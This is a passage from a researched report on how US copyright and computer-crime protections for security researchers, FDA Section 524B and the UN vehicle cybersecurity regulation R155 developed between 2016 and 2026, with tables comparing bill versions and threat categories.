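The Librarian removed many of these limits in 2018. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2018) dropped the list of eligible product types, so hospital equipment qualified. It also dropped the ban on testing medical devices that patients use. The testing environment no longer had to be "controlled," but it still had to be designed to avoid harm.

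Under the first two versions of the copyright exemption, a researcher who broke any other law could also lose the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2021 rule replaced this condition with a warning that other laws still apply. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption but refused a similar one for research on AI systems.

The exemption has never allowed researchers to distribute tools for breaking software locks, which a separate part of section 1201 restricts. It also does not protect researchers from contract, trade secret or defamation claims. An equivalent exemption in English law would not have helped Garcia's team, because Volkswagen sued over confidential information.

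### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers who test their own pump have the owner's permission, but those who test a connected car may also reach computers that belong to the phone company, the manufacturer or other drivers.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. It took its definition of such research almost word for word from the copyright exemption. Looking for flaws to extort money from a product's owner does not count as good faith.

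Like the FDA's guidance, this policy directs officials but gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and the department can withdraw it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and companies can still sue under the federal act. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that researchers doubt whether such improvements will last.

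### I Am The Cavalry

Some researchers tried to influence companies and regulators directly. In 2013, the security specialists Joshua Corman and Nicholas Percoco founded I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group concerned with products that can injure people. In August 2014, a year before the Jeep recall, the group published an open letter asking carmakers to adopt its Five Star Automotive Cyber Safety Program. The "stars" were five subjects on which each company should tell the public what it was doing, and the Jeep attack later showed why each one mattered.

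| Star | What the carmaker should explain | What happened with the Jeep |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by design | How it builds and tests secure software | Some entertainment systems accepted connections from the phone network |
| Third-party collaboration | How outsiders can report flaws | The researchers' publication date seems to have hastened the company's response |
| Evidence capture | How cars record signs of an attack | The car reported nothing to the manufacturer during hundreds of attacks |
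| Security updates | How it will repair cars quickly | Owners needed a USB stick or a visit to a dealer |
| Segmentation and isolation | How it keeps an attack on one system from reaching others | Attackers could replace the gateway chip's software |

This was a modest request, because a company could earn every star by describing its methods, even poor ones. The descriptions would still have given buyers and regulators something to compare.

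In January 2016 the group published a similar document for medicine, the Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices. It covered most of the same topics but put more weight on resilience, since a pump under attack must still treat the patient. The FDA's draft guidance that month also favoured disclosure policies, but the timing doesn't show whether the group influenced the FDA or the reverse.

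Researchers and the FDA also began working together in public. In January 2019 the FDA and I Am The Cavalry launched the WeHeartHackers campaign, which asked manufacturers to bring their devices to the DEF CON conference. That August, researchers tested devices in a mock hospital at the conference's Biohacking Village, with manufacturers and FDA staff present. Researchers no longer had to buy expensive equipment second-hand, and they could show a flaw directly to the engineers who would have to fix it. However, manufacturers chose which devices to bring, and the manufacturers with the worst security had the least reason to come.

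### The first disclosure programmes

In June 2015, Tesla began paying for reports of security flaws. GM opened a programme in January 2016 and promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules, though at first it offered no money. Fiat Chrysler followed in July 2016, a year after the Jeep recall, with rewards of $150 to $1,500. Philips was among the first medical device makers to publish a disclosure policy.

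EFF later counted Tesla among the more responsible companies and called such promises sincere and legally enforceable. It still objected to companies having the power to decide when outsiders may embarrass them.

A 2016 case shows how much a manufacturer's attitude could matter. Radcliffe found that the OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump from the Johnson & Johnson company Animas, also accepted forged radio commands. He reported this through his employer, the security company Rapid7, and Johnson & Johnson worked with him, whereas Medtronic, by his account, had not returned his calls in 2011. In October 2016, Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 patients to explain how to reduce the risk, for example by turning off the pump's radio link.

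The new legal protections can't explain the difference, because Radcliffe's findings came out on 4 October 2016, more than three weeks before anyone could use the copyright exemption and nearly six years before the Justice Department's policy.

By 2022 a researcher in the United States had several kinds of protection, each with gaps.

| Legal risk | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a software lock | The copyright exemption | It needs renewal every three years |
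| Federal charges for computer misuse | The Justice Department's policy | The department can withdraw it |
| A lawsuit from the manufacturer | The manufacturer's own promise | It binds only that company |
| Lawsuits from other companies | No general protection | Suppliers and network operators may still sue |

### Did legal protection lead to more reports?

Companies that treat researchers as collaborators encourage more reports, according to Lawfare. This is plausible, but the available counts are weak evidence for it. The FDA's list of cybersecurity alerts grew faster from 2017 on, just after the copyright exemption took effect.

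Legal protection for researchers and the number of published FDA alerts increased together, but several other things changed in the same period. The FDA finished its guidance on devices already in use in December 2016, manufacturers were opening disclosure programmes, and the St. Jude dispute had drawn attention to implants. Nine alerts in seven years are far too few to separate the effects of these changes. The list also includes only what the FDA chose to publish, and the number of reports that researchers sent to manufacturers may have followed a different pattern.

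Researchers had also attacked the Medtronic defibrillator, the Impala, the Hospira pumps and the Jeep before any of the new federal protections existed, so important discoveries did not require legal protection. But this record is biased too, because it leaves out researchers who gave up for fear of a lawsuit.

Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, interviewed 20 security researchers, who named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as sources of legal risk. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain. Those interviews covered 130 projects and incidents from a period of more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals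 who help researchers in legal trouble.

Some of the researchers had abandoned projects or kept their findings to themselves. Three said strangers had offered them "life-changing money" for flaws they had never reported, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary from disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection. When fear of the law keeps researchers from reporting a flaw, it can go unrepaired and can end up being sold.

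Pisaniello and colleagues report that contract law worried the researchers most, well ahead of the CFAA and the copyright act. A product's terms of use may forbid testing it or publishing the results, and neither the copyright exemption nor the Justice Department's policy changes those terms. Some participants said the exemption did not fully remove even their fears about copyright. The Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School (2024) was still publishing a guide to researchers' legal risks nearly nine years after the first version of the exemption, including advice on handling letters that threaten legal action.

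The interviews are good evidence that legal risk suppresses some reports, but they can't show how common this is because Park and Thomas sought out people who had experienced legal risk. They also don't measure whether reporting rose after 2016. A better test would compare the number of private reports a manufacturer received before and after it promised not to sue.

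## 2017–2026: how Congress made medical device cybersecurity a condition of sale

In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Many medical devices run Windows, and some still lacked the patch. The attackers had not aimed at medical devices, but a later investigation found that the malware had affected products from at least two device manufacturers, according to GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023). In *AHA Writes to Senate in Support of The PATCH Act*, Hughes (2022) told two senators on behalf of the American Hospital Association that WannaCry was the first cyberattack the FBI had seen stop medical devices from working because of flaws in the devices themselves.

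WannaCry also weakened an argument from 2011, when users of a diabetes forum doubted that a hacker could make money from an insulin pump. With ransomware, an attacker can make money from any machine that a hospital urgently needs back, even without knowing what the machine does.

Attacks that affect medical devices have remained uncommon, though. GAO reported in 2023 that available data on hospital incidents did not show device flaws to be among the most common ways attackers got in.

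### Flaws in shared software

The FDA's next alerts followed warnings from researchers. In October 2019 the agency issued an alert about URGENT/11, a group of flaws in networking software that many manufacturers had built into their products. In March 2020 it issued another about SweynTooth, a similar group of flaws in Bluetooth software. Before these two, nearly every alert had concerned a single manufacturer's devices. Five of the seven entries in the FDA's list from October 2019 to March 2022 concerned software that several manufacturers used.

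A flaw in shared software is hard to deal with because the people responsible for a device may not know the device contains that software. A pump manufacturer buys an operating system from one company, which may have bought its networking code from another, and a hospital knows even less about what is inside. In December 2021, when attackers were widely exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free program that other software uses to record events, the FDA could only ask manufacturers to check whether they used it. In March 2022, the FDA announced flaws in every version of Axeda, a tool that lets technicians operate equipment over the internet. An attacker could use them to take full control of a device's operating system.

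To remedy this, the FDA wanted a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in a product. A hospital that hears about a flaw in Axeda can use these lists to find which of its machines contain the software.

### What the FDA asked for in 2018

The FDA had already raised this idea in April 2018, eleven months after WannaCry, in its action plan on device safety. The FDA said in the plan that it would consider seeking powers to require three things:

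- Manufacturers would design devices so that they could receive security updates, and would give the FDA evidence of this before sale.
- They would give a software bill of materials to the FDA and to customers.
- They would adopt policies for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities.

Each of these corresponds to a problem from the previous decade. Medtronic could not update its old insulin pumps, hospitals did not know what their devices contained, and Hospira had refused to check whether its other pumps shared the flaws that Billy Rios reported.

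The FDA also explained in the plan that imposing a new safety measure on a whole type of device already on the market generally required a regulation, which takes a long time to write. The agency therefore often asked manufacturers one by one to act voluntarily, which it admitted was "not always effective".

A fourth proposal was a board of outside experts in security, engineering and medicine that would assess serious flaws, settle disputes and send a team to investigate suspected attacks. Such a board could have helped in the St. Jude dispute of 2016.

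AdvaMed, the device makers' main trade association, suggested in comments that the FDA might need new legal authority to require a software bill of materials (Mulero, 2018, *AdvaMed Raises Concerns Over FDA’s Medical Device Safety Action Plan*). It was willing to support an advisory board, but not "a separate or parallel regulator", partly because the board would handle confidential information. Section 524B did not create the board.

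### Did the FDA need a new law?

In its March 2022 budget request, the FDA told Congress that it lacked adequate authority to make manufacturers address cybersecurity. *FDA's legislative wish list includes device cybersecurity, a generic exclusivity fix* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quotes the agency's requests. In addition to what it had sought in the 2018 plan, the FDA now wanted manufacturers to show that devices already on the market were secure and to tell the public when they learned of a vulnerability.

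Before Congress acted, the FDA had been asking about cybersecurity in its device reviews for years. Its officials told GAO that they considered cybersecurity when judging whether a device was safe and effective, regardless of the formal requirements. But a manufacturer could dispute how far the FDA's general authority over safety and effectiveness covered cybersecurity.

The risk of such a dispute grew in June 2022, when the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make rules on certain major questions. According to Lawfare, some other agencies already denied that their safety powers covered cyberattacks, and the ruling strengthened their position. The FDA probably could have kept demanding better security from individual companies, but a statute would make those demands much harder to challenge.

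### The bill's route through Congress in 2022

Representatives Michael Burgess (R) and Angie Craig (D) introduced the Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care (PATCH) Act on 15 March 2022. Senators Bill Cassidy (R) and Tammy Baldwin (D) introduced a Senate version on 31 March, according to Ripon Advance's *Cassidy, Burgess offer bipartisan, bicameral bill to protect, update healthcare cybersecurity*.

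Few bills become law on their own, but a larger bill that could include other measures was due that year. Drug and device companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and every five years Congress has to renew the agency's power to collect them. Lawmakers customarily attach other FDA provisions to the renewal because nobody wants the reviews to stop, as Ropes & Gray's *Congress Enacts Clean Reauthorization of FDA User Fees Leaving Uncertain Future* (2022) explains.

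The House put its own version of the PATCH Act into the renewal bill. The bill's sponsor, Anna Eshoo, had co-signed the 2011 letter that led to GAO's audit of the FDA. A House committee approved the bill 55 to 0, according to AdvaMed, and the full House passed it 392 to 28 on 8 June, according to MeriTalk.

The bill then met opposition in the Senate, for reasons mostly unrelated to hacking. In July, Senator Richard Burr, the senior Republican on the health committee, introduced a renewal bill that left out nearly all the added policies, which he argued endangered drugs for rare diseases, intellectual property and private innovation. The Senate's package also included disputed provisions on laboratory tests, cosmetics and dietary supplements.

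The FDA's authority to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September, and the agency expected its money for reviews to last only about five weeks after that. Days before the deadline, Democrats accepted a renewal without major additions, as Al-Faruque (2022), in *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms*, reported. Congress dropped even provisions that both chambers supported. (The HIPAA Journal's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Requirements Stripped from FDA Reauthorization Bill* (2022) blamed the FDA for giving in to Republican senators, but the deal was between members of Congress, and the FDA had asked for the cybersecurity rules.)

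Joshua Corman, co-founder of I Am The Cavalry and then at the security company Claroty, called the removal "a missed opportunity for leadership" in HealthITSecurity's *Experts Weigh in on Medical Device Security Exit from FDA User Fee*.

The setback lasted three months. Akin Gump's *As 'Skinny' FDA User Fee Reauthorizations Cross Finish Line* (2022) pointed out that Congress had renewed some smaller FDA programmes only until 16 December, so it would have to return to FDA legislation before the end of the year. The committee leaders had also promised to reconsider the dropped provisions. On 29 December 2022 the president signed a government-wide spending law, whose section 3305 added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

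The timing therefore depended heavily on the legislative calendar. Researchers and the FDA had made the case for a law by 2018, but the provision did not pass until Congress could attach it to a larger bill that had to pass.

### Hospitals and device makers

Hospitals wanted the law because they had bought the vulnerable devices and dealt with the consequences when an attack shut the devices down. Hughes, writing for nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, told the senators that manufacturers should be accountable for building in security and for updating their devices as threats changed. She asked for one addition, an assurance that a security update would not put a device's FDA approval at risk. Hospitals had seen in 2015 how FDA review could delay a more secure version of a pump.

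The manufacturers' position is harder to establish. AdvaMed praised the House for passing the renewal bill, but the bill also contained a fee agreement with the FDA in which AdvaMed had a strong interest. In October 2022 it said it would fight for several of the dropped provisions, including reform of the rules for laboratory tests, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed seeks diagnostics reform in December budget bill*. In December, it welcomed the spending bill's provisions on medical devices. AdvaMed therefore supported two large packages that contained cybersecurity rules, which is weaker evidence that it wanted those rules than a campaign for them would be.

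### How the bill changed before it became law

The final text was narrower than both the U.S. Senate's *PATCH Act* (2022) and the version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7667*.

| | PATCH Act, March | House bill, June | Law, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | Those with software, or intended to connect to the internet | Those with software, an ability to connect or vulnerable features | Only those with all three |
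| How long patches must continue | The device's whole life | The device's whole life | No period stated |
| Who gets the software bill of materials | The FDA and users | Users, through the labelling | The FDA |
| Express power to find a device not equivalent because of weak security information | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the FDA can add requirements | By published order or another process | By published order | By regulation |
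| New grounds for treating a device as illegal to sell (adulterated or misbranded) | Yes | Yes | No |

Nearly every change made the law easier for manufacturers. Some were sensible: the House bill, for example, would have counted a simple thermometer with a chip and no connections as a "cyber device" unless the FDA exempted it. Dropping the promise of lifelong patches matters more, because hospitals often keep equipment long after its manufacturer would like to stop supporting it.

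The FDA kept more power than the table shows. Congress added a note that Section 524B does not affect the agency's existing authority over the safety of devices, including those it had already cleared. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, says that the agency still considers cybersecurity when deciding whether a device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and that poor security information in the labelling can make a device misbranded under provisions that predate 2022.

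### Section 524B, clause by clause

Section 524B applies to anyone who asks the FDA for permission to sell a "cyber device". It covers both 510(k) submissions and the stricter premarket approval. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines a cyber device as one that:

1. includes software that the company has validated, installed or authorised;
2. "has the ability to connect to the internet";
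3. has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The final wording covers devices with the "ability" to connect. The PATCH Act covered devices "intended" to connect, so a manufacturer might have argued that its pump was not covered because it was meant for a closed hospital network. In its guidance, the FDA interprets "ability" broadly and counts Bluetooth links and USB ports, since an attacker can reach a device through other equipment.

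#### A plan for flaws found after sale

The first duty is to give the FDA a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time" once the device is on the market. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the requirement that most directly concerns outside researchers and almost exactly what the FDA requested in 2018. A manufacturer that ignored a researcher today, as Jay Radcliffe said Medtronic had ignored him, would probably be failing to follow a plan it had filed with the FDA.

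However, Congress left much to the company. It did not specify how many days count as a "reasonable time", whereas the FDA had offered in its 2016 guidance to excuse companies from reporting if they fixed dangerous flaws within 60 days. The clause also does not require a safe harbour, so a company can accept a researcher's report and still threaten to sue.

#### A duty to design securely and to issue patches

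The second clause requires processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. The company must also supply updates, on a regular cycle it can justify for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks". Congress took the idea of an uncontrolled risk from the FDA's advice on devices already in use.

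A company could hardly meet this duty with a device like the MiniMed pumps that Medtronic recalled in 2019, which could not accept patches. The law also covers "related systems," so it includes equipment like St. Jude's bedside transmitter, which a law limited to implants would have missed.

Congress required reasonable assurance that a device is secure, without listing particular protections such as passwords or encryption. This makes the law slower to go out of date, but reviewers must decide what reasonable assurance means for each product.

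#### A list of software components

The third duty is to give the FDA a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. This addresses the problem that URGENT/11, SweynTooth and Log4j exposed.

The clause helps hospitals less than the FDA's proposal would have. If only the FDA has the list, a hospital still has to wait for someone to tell it which machines contain a faulty component. To address this, the FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers disclose third-party software and other security information to users. A company can decline, but it may then have to defend its labelling to a reviewer.

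#### Further rules and exemptions

The fourth clause lets the FDA add requirements by regulation, and another provision lets it exempt types of device if it publishes a list of them. Adding requirements is slow because the FDA must usually propose a regulation and consider public comments first. The House bill would have let the agency add them by publishing an order, so it could have responded faster to a new kind of attack.

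### Incomplete submissions and longer guidance

Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023. Submissions made before that date did not have to meet the new requirements, as the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara told its clients in *Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022* (2023).

The FDA then explained in *Cybersecurity in medical devices*, its policy on refusing to accept submissions, how it would enforce the law. Under this policy, the agency returns an incomplete application instead of starting a full review. To give companies time to adjust, the FDA did not expect complete cybersecurity information until 1 October 2023. From then on, a company that left out its disclosure plan or software bill of materials risked a delay before reviewers considered whether its device worked.

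This is a powerful way to enforce a rule, and it takes the FDA little effort. A company needs the agency's permission to sell its device and has to supply the documents to get it, so the FDA doesn't have to find a vulnerable device, prove that it is dangerous and persuade the manufacturer to recall it. But a complete file can still describe a badly designed product, so after accepting the file, FDA staff must judge whether the protections are good enough.

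It is unclear how often the FDA has used this power. A GAO report that Congress ordered in the same law gave no count of refusals, but it came out in December 2023, less than three months after the October deadline. FDA officials told the auditors that it was too early to know whether their agency needed more authority.

The FDA also rewrote its advice to manufacturers:

- **September 2023:** A final version replaces the 2014 guidance, five years after the action plan had promised an update.
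- **June 2025:** A new edition adds a section on how to comply with Section 524B.
- **February 2026:** The current edition ties cybersecurity to the FDA's revised rules on manufacturers' quality systems, which now incorporate an international standard.

Under the current guidance, FDA reviewers will consider five security objectives: authenticity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to receive updates promptly and securely. Radcliffe's pump would have failed on the first two. The guidance also covers devices that are not cyber devices, including ones that don't connect to anything, but the FDA expects less from lower-risk products. In its example, a stand-alone thermometer needs little protection, while one that feeds readings into an automatic treatment system needs much more.

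The guidance is still only advice, but a company can no longer decline to address security. Before 2023, it could have argued that it was free to decline.

### Enforcement after sale

The law gives the FDA one new way to act against a company after a device has gone on sale. Under the 2026 guidance, failing to comply with the second clause, on secure design and patches, is a "prohibited act", which can lead to court action. The guidance does not apply that term to failures involving the disclosure plan or the software bill of materials. The FDA seems to enforce those duties mainly through its power to hold up a submission, so a company that filed a good disclosure plan and later ignored researchers might face weaker consequences than one that failed to issue a patch.

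The best-known penalty for poor device security since 2023 came under a different law, the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money dishonestly. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. A former employee had started the case. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine, because it alleged that Illumina had misrepresented the machines' security. The settlement did not establish that the company was liable.

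The FDA had warned laboratories in June 2022 about a flaw in several Illumina machines, including two models for medical diagnosis. That warning could prompt repairs, but with the later settlement, weak security also cost the company money. Whistleblowers in such cases receive part of the settlement, which gives employees a reason to come forward. This route works only when the government is a customer, and it rewards insiders more readily than outside researchers.

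In January 2025 the FDA warned about flaws in patient monitors sold under the names Contec and Epsimed. The monitors display vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure in hospitals and at home. The agency had issued the same kind of warning about Hospira's pumps ten years earlier.

As of September 2026, this was the only alert the FDA had added to its list since Section 524B took effect, compared with three in 2022 alone. The drop isn't yet evidence that the law has made hospitals safer, because most of their equipment is older than the law. The count also depends on which flaws the FDA decides deserve an alert, and CISA publishes many more advisories of its own.

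More recent work has focused on making the new duties practical. In April 2026 the FDA listed a paper from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, on the difficulty of making software bills of materials consistent. If one company lists a component under its product name and another lists it under its supplier's name, a hospital searching for the component may miss some of its affected machines. In June the agency added a paper on penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its product so that it can find weaknesses before criminals do.

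### Devices already in use

Section 524B applies to a device submitted to the FDA before 29 March 2023 only if the manufacturer later changes it enough to need a new submission. The FDA had asked for power over marketed devices in its 2022 budget request, but Congress did not extend the new duties to them.

This leaves out a lot of equipment. An FBI notice from September 2022, cited by GAO, reported that 53 percent of connected medical devices and other connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. An MRI scanner can remain in use for decades, long after its manufacturer stops supplying updates. Security specialists warned about this while the bill was still in Congress, according to DHInsights' *Congressional actions will secure new medical devices, but what about legacy tech?* (2022).

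Starting with new products made sense because a manufacturer can change a design fairly cheaply before sale, but may be unable to repair a 15-year-old scanner at a reasonable price. If the law had required every old device to meet the new standard at once, hospitals might have had to switch off machines that patients needed. Still, Congress could have required manufacturers to announce how long they would support each product. That would have helped hospitals plan replacements without forcing anyone to rebuild old machines.

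The FDA can still use its older powers over these devices, including recalls, but it generally does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain them. A hospital can separate an old device from the rest of its network, pay for extra support or replace it. Some organisations GAO interviewed said suppliers might charge extra for protections such as encryption or antivirus software.

Small hospitals have the hardest time getting federal help with device security. GAO interviewed 25 organisations, and 14 of the 19 that represented hospitals, clinicians or patients reported difficulty getting this help. Eight said they or their members had trouble understanding the government's warnings, and six said they did not always know whom to contact. None of the six device manufacturers reported such problems. A researcher's finding may therefore reach the manufacturer and the FDA quickly, while the people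 running the vulnerable device struggle to find out what to do.

In April 2025, as the AHA noted, a House subcommittee held a hearing on security threats in older medical devices, but the duties in Section 524B still apply only to new submissions.

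## 2016–2026: how the UN vehicle cybersecurity regulation was written and applied

A UN task force on car cybersecurity first met on 21 December 2016, a week before the FDA finished its guidance on medical devices already in use. Governments could make the task force's requirements binding as conditions of type approval, without an act of Congress.

Governments agree on such conditions in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. In November 2016, sixteen months after the Jeep recall, WP.29 set up the task force to write requirements for cybersecurity and for over-the-air updates, which are software updates that a car receives wirelessly.

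### Who wrote the rule

The task force had two chairs, Darren Handley of Britain's Department for Transport and Tetsuya Niikuni of the Japanese laboratory that examines new vehicle models for the government. *Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues* (Shields, 2017) lists sixteen countries and the European Commission as participants. China and the United States took part, although neither had joined the 1958 Agreement on type approval.

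Eight organisations also took part, including OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers; the standards bodies ISO and SAE; the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU); and FIA, which represents motoring clubs. None of the eight was a group of independent security researchers. The carmakers were especially well placed to influence the task force, because its secretary came from OICA and Hyundai, according to *WP２９における自動車セキュリティ基準の議論の現状* (Niikuni, 2019), a talk in Japanese on the state of the negotiations.

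The members had several documents to start from. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, an index of the forum's papers, lists a draft guideline on cybersecurity and data protection that Germany and Japan had revised, a set of principles from Handley's department, NHTSA's best practices for modern vehicles, and an ITU draft on secure software updates. WP.29 adopted the cybersecurity guideline in March 2017. It called for cars to detect a cyberattack and warn the driver, but like the FDA's advice, it was not binding.

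In August 2017, three months after WannaCry, the UN official François Guichard argued for going further. He asked his audience to imagine the same malware in the transport system, and wrote that this vision was "probably sufficient to justify immediate action". His example was a criminal attack on ordinary computers rather than the Jeep hack, so research on cars was not the only argument for the rule.

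Guichard also told businesses that an international regulation would give them a "safe harbor", uniform requirements and simpler exports. He seems to have meant that a company that met an agreed rule would know where it stood. (This is not the safe harbour that researchers ask for.)

### How far published attacks shaped the threat list

The task force began with a table of threats. Handley's department supplied a first list in February 2017. The carmakers and suppliers, ITU and the Netherlands contributed to the next version (GlobalAutoRegs, *Table of potential cybersecurity threats*, 2017). In June, Japan added protections, some of them from OICA. By August the table had eleven categories of threat and the task force had drafted 25 protections. Nakao sets these out in full in *UNECE WP29/TFCS Regulation standards on threats analysis (cybersecurity) and OTA (software update)*.

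The people doing this work certainly knew about published attacks. In February 2017 the task force received *Cyber Security and Resilience of smart cars* (2016), a report from ENISA, the EU's network security agency. Its introduction describes the Jeep attack, as well as a flaw that let researchers unlock BMWs remotely and a weakness in remote keys that affected perhaps 100 million Volkswagens. ENISA had consulted Joshua Corman of I Am The Cavalry, and it recommended that carmakers improve their contacts with security researchers. According to Guichard, advocacy groups had also presented cases of malicious interference to WP.29. When Niikuni explained in 2019 why cars needed a cybersecurity rule, the only example he worked through was the Jeep attack.

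The finished list also resembles the published research. It includes infected media, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and attacks that go through a gateway to send false messages on the car's internal network. American researchers had demonstrated all of these between 2010 and 2015.

But the resemblance doesn't prove that the research was the source, because a competent engineer could have thought of the same threats. The ITU Association of Japan's *Standardization Trends in Security Technologies for* (2019) says instead that the UN based its work on threats summarised in agreements between carmakers in each country. R155 names no attacks or researchers, so nobody can trace each threat on its list to a source. Most likely, many of the examples came from outside research, and governments and carmakers decided which ones to include and how to word them.

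### From the 2018 proposal to the vote

The task force submitted a draft regulation in November 2018. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018) reprints the official reports of the meetings that followed. Japan wanted to adopt the draft at once, in early 2019, but several others objected.

The longest argument was about old cars. FIA complained that the draft did not reflect its position on a car's lifetime, and Spain worried that the draft gave no guarantee over the whole life cycle. OICA questioned whether the 1958 Agreement covered cars after production had ended. The UN secretariat replied that some emissions rules already contained requirements for vehicles in use. The task force never agreed on how long manufacturers must support a car, and Handley said national rules would apply instead.

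The European Commission raised a different problem. Countries must accept one another's approvals, so it wanted clear criteria for passing and failing, but the draft had few. Handley had said in 2018, in *Cyber Security and the work of a UNECE task force*, that the regulation would rest on "a subjective assessment by an authority".

Independent parts distributors wanted manufacturers to share data and functions with authorised outsiders, so that other companies could keep servicing the cars. OICA, the carmakers' international association, answered that access rights were not a cybersecurity matter. France thought a security rule should not freeze the repair market, but that wider access could be dangerous. The final text leaves access rights to other laws.

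In 2019 the task force tested whether the draft would work in practice. The manufacturers that took part accounted for 70 percent of global car sales. In September Handley reported that the trial had been positive. Most of its lessons were to go into a separate interpretation document, although Spain had wanted them in the regulation.

The trial left some questions open. In November 2019, according to Niikuni, the members were still discussing whether the approving side should test a sample vehicle. They eventually made these tests compulsory. OICA was still proposing changes to the threat list in February 2020.

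WP.29 adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted for it and one abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions concerning the approval* (2020). The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, just over four years after the task force first met.

### How a manufacturer gets approval

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155*, a manufacturer needs a certificate for how it handles cybersecurity, then a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The requirements below come from the current text (2025).

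#### The certificate

To get the certificate, a manufacturer must show a national approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning documented processes for finding and assessing risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and responding to them "within a reasonable timeframe". The manufacturer must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers, the area where Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the flaws in 2011.

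The system must cover development, production and the period after production, which lasts until no vehicle of that type is in operation. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

#### The vehicle type

For each type of vehicle, the procedure has five steps:

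1. **Risk assessment.** The manufacturer identifies the critical parts of the vehicle and carries out an "exhaustive" assessment of the risks. This includes how the parts affect one another and how they interact with outside systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat in the regulation's Annex 5.
2. **Mitigation.** It protects the vehicle against the risks it has found, using the measures in Annex 5 where they are relevant and others where they are not enough.
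3. **Testing.** It tests whether these protections work.
4. **Checks by the authority.** The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, examines the documents and tests a vehicle. It tests a sample of the protections and concentrates on risks that the assessment rated as high.
5. **Decision.** The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out a listed threat, failed to protect against a risk it had identified, tested too little or supplied too little information.

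The vehicle itself must help to detect attacks and record data that investigators can analyse afterwards. The Jeep had done neither.

#### After approval

The manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles on the road and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. If they don't, the authority can order the manufacturer to fix them. If the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose approval for every vehicle type that relied on it.

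This gives regulators more power over products already sold than Section 524B gives the FDA. But R155 is weaker on vulnerability disclosure. Section 524B requires a plan for coordinated disclosure, while R155 does not mention disclosure policies or outside researchers, even though such researchers' work helped to justify the rule. A manufacturer that monitors vulnerabilities properly will presumably read researchers' reports, but R155 does not require it to publish an address for reports, reply to researchers or promise not to sue them.

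### One row of Annex 5

Part A of the regulation's Annex 5 lists seven groups of threats. *Identifying Cybersecurity Focus Areas in Connected Cars*, a study by Huq, Vosseler and Baba for the security company Trend Micro, counts 30 narrower descriptions and 69 examples into which the regulation divides these groups. Part B matches the threats to protections in the vehicle, and Part C matches them to protections elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers.

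Miller and Valasek first got into the Jeep through its entertainment system, which accepted connections from the phone network. Row 29.1 of Part A describes this kind of weakness: "Superfluous internet ports left open, providing access to network systems." A manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle today would have to consider this weakness in its risk assessment and decide how serious the threat was for that vehicle. Part B lists the corresponding mitigation as M23, "Cybersecurity best practices for software and hardware development shall be followed."

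The manufacturer might, for example, close all the ports the car does not need, then scan the car from the phone network to confirm they are closed. It would put the results in its file, and the authority could repeat the scan on a sample vehicle.

The next row, 29.2, matches the rest of the attack even more closely. It describes an attacker who uses an unprotected gateway to reach another part of the car's network and send "arbitrary CAN bus messages". Its mitigation adds best practices for system design and integration.

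Neither row requires a manufacturer to close a port or to make the gateway check its software, the step that Miller thought would have stopped him. Nakao's 2017 slides gave concrete examples, such as signing software updates and dividing the car's network into separate zones. According to Niikuni, by 2019 the draft placed specific measures like these in guidance that manufacturers did not have to follow. The general statement about best practices has the same wording in the regulation as in the 2017 draft.

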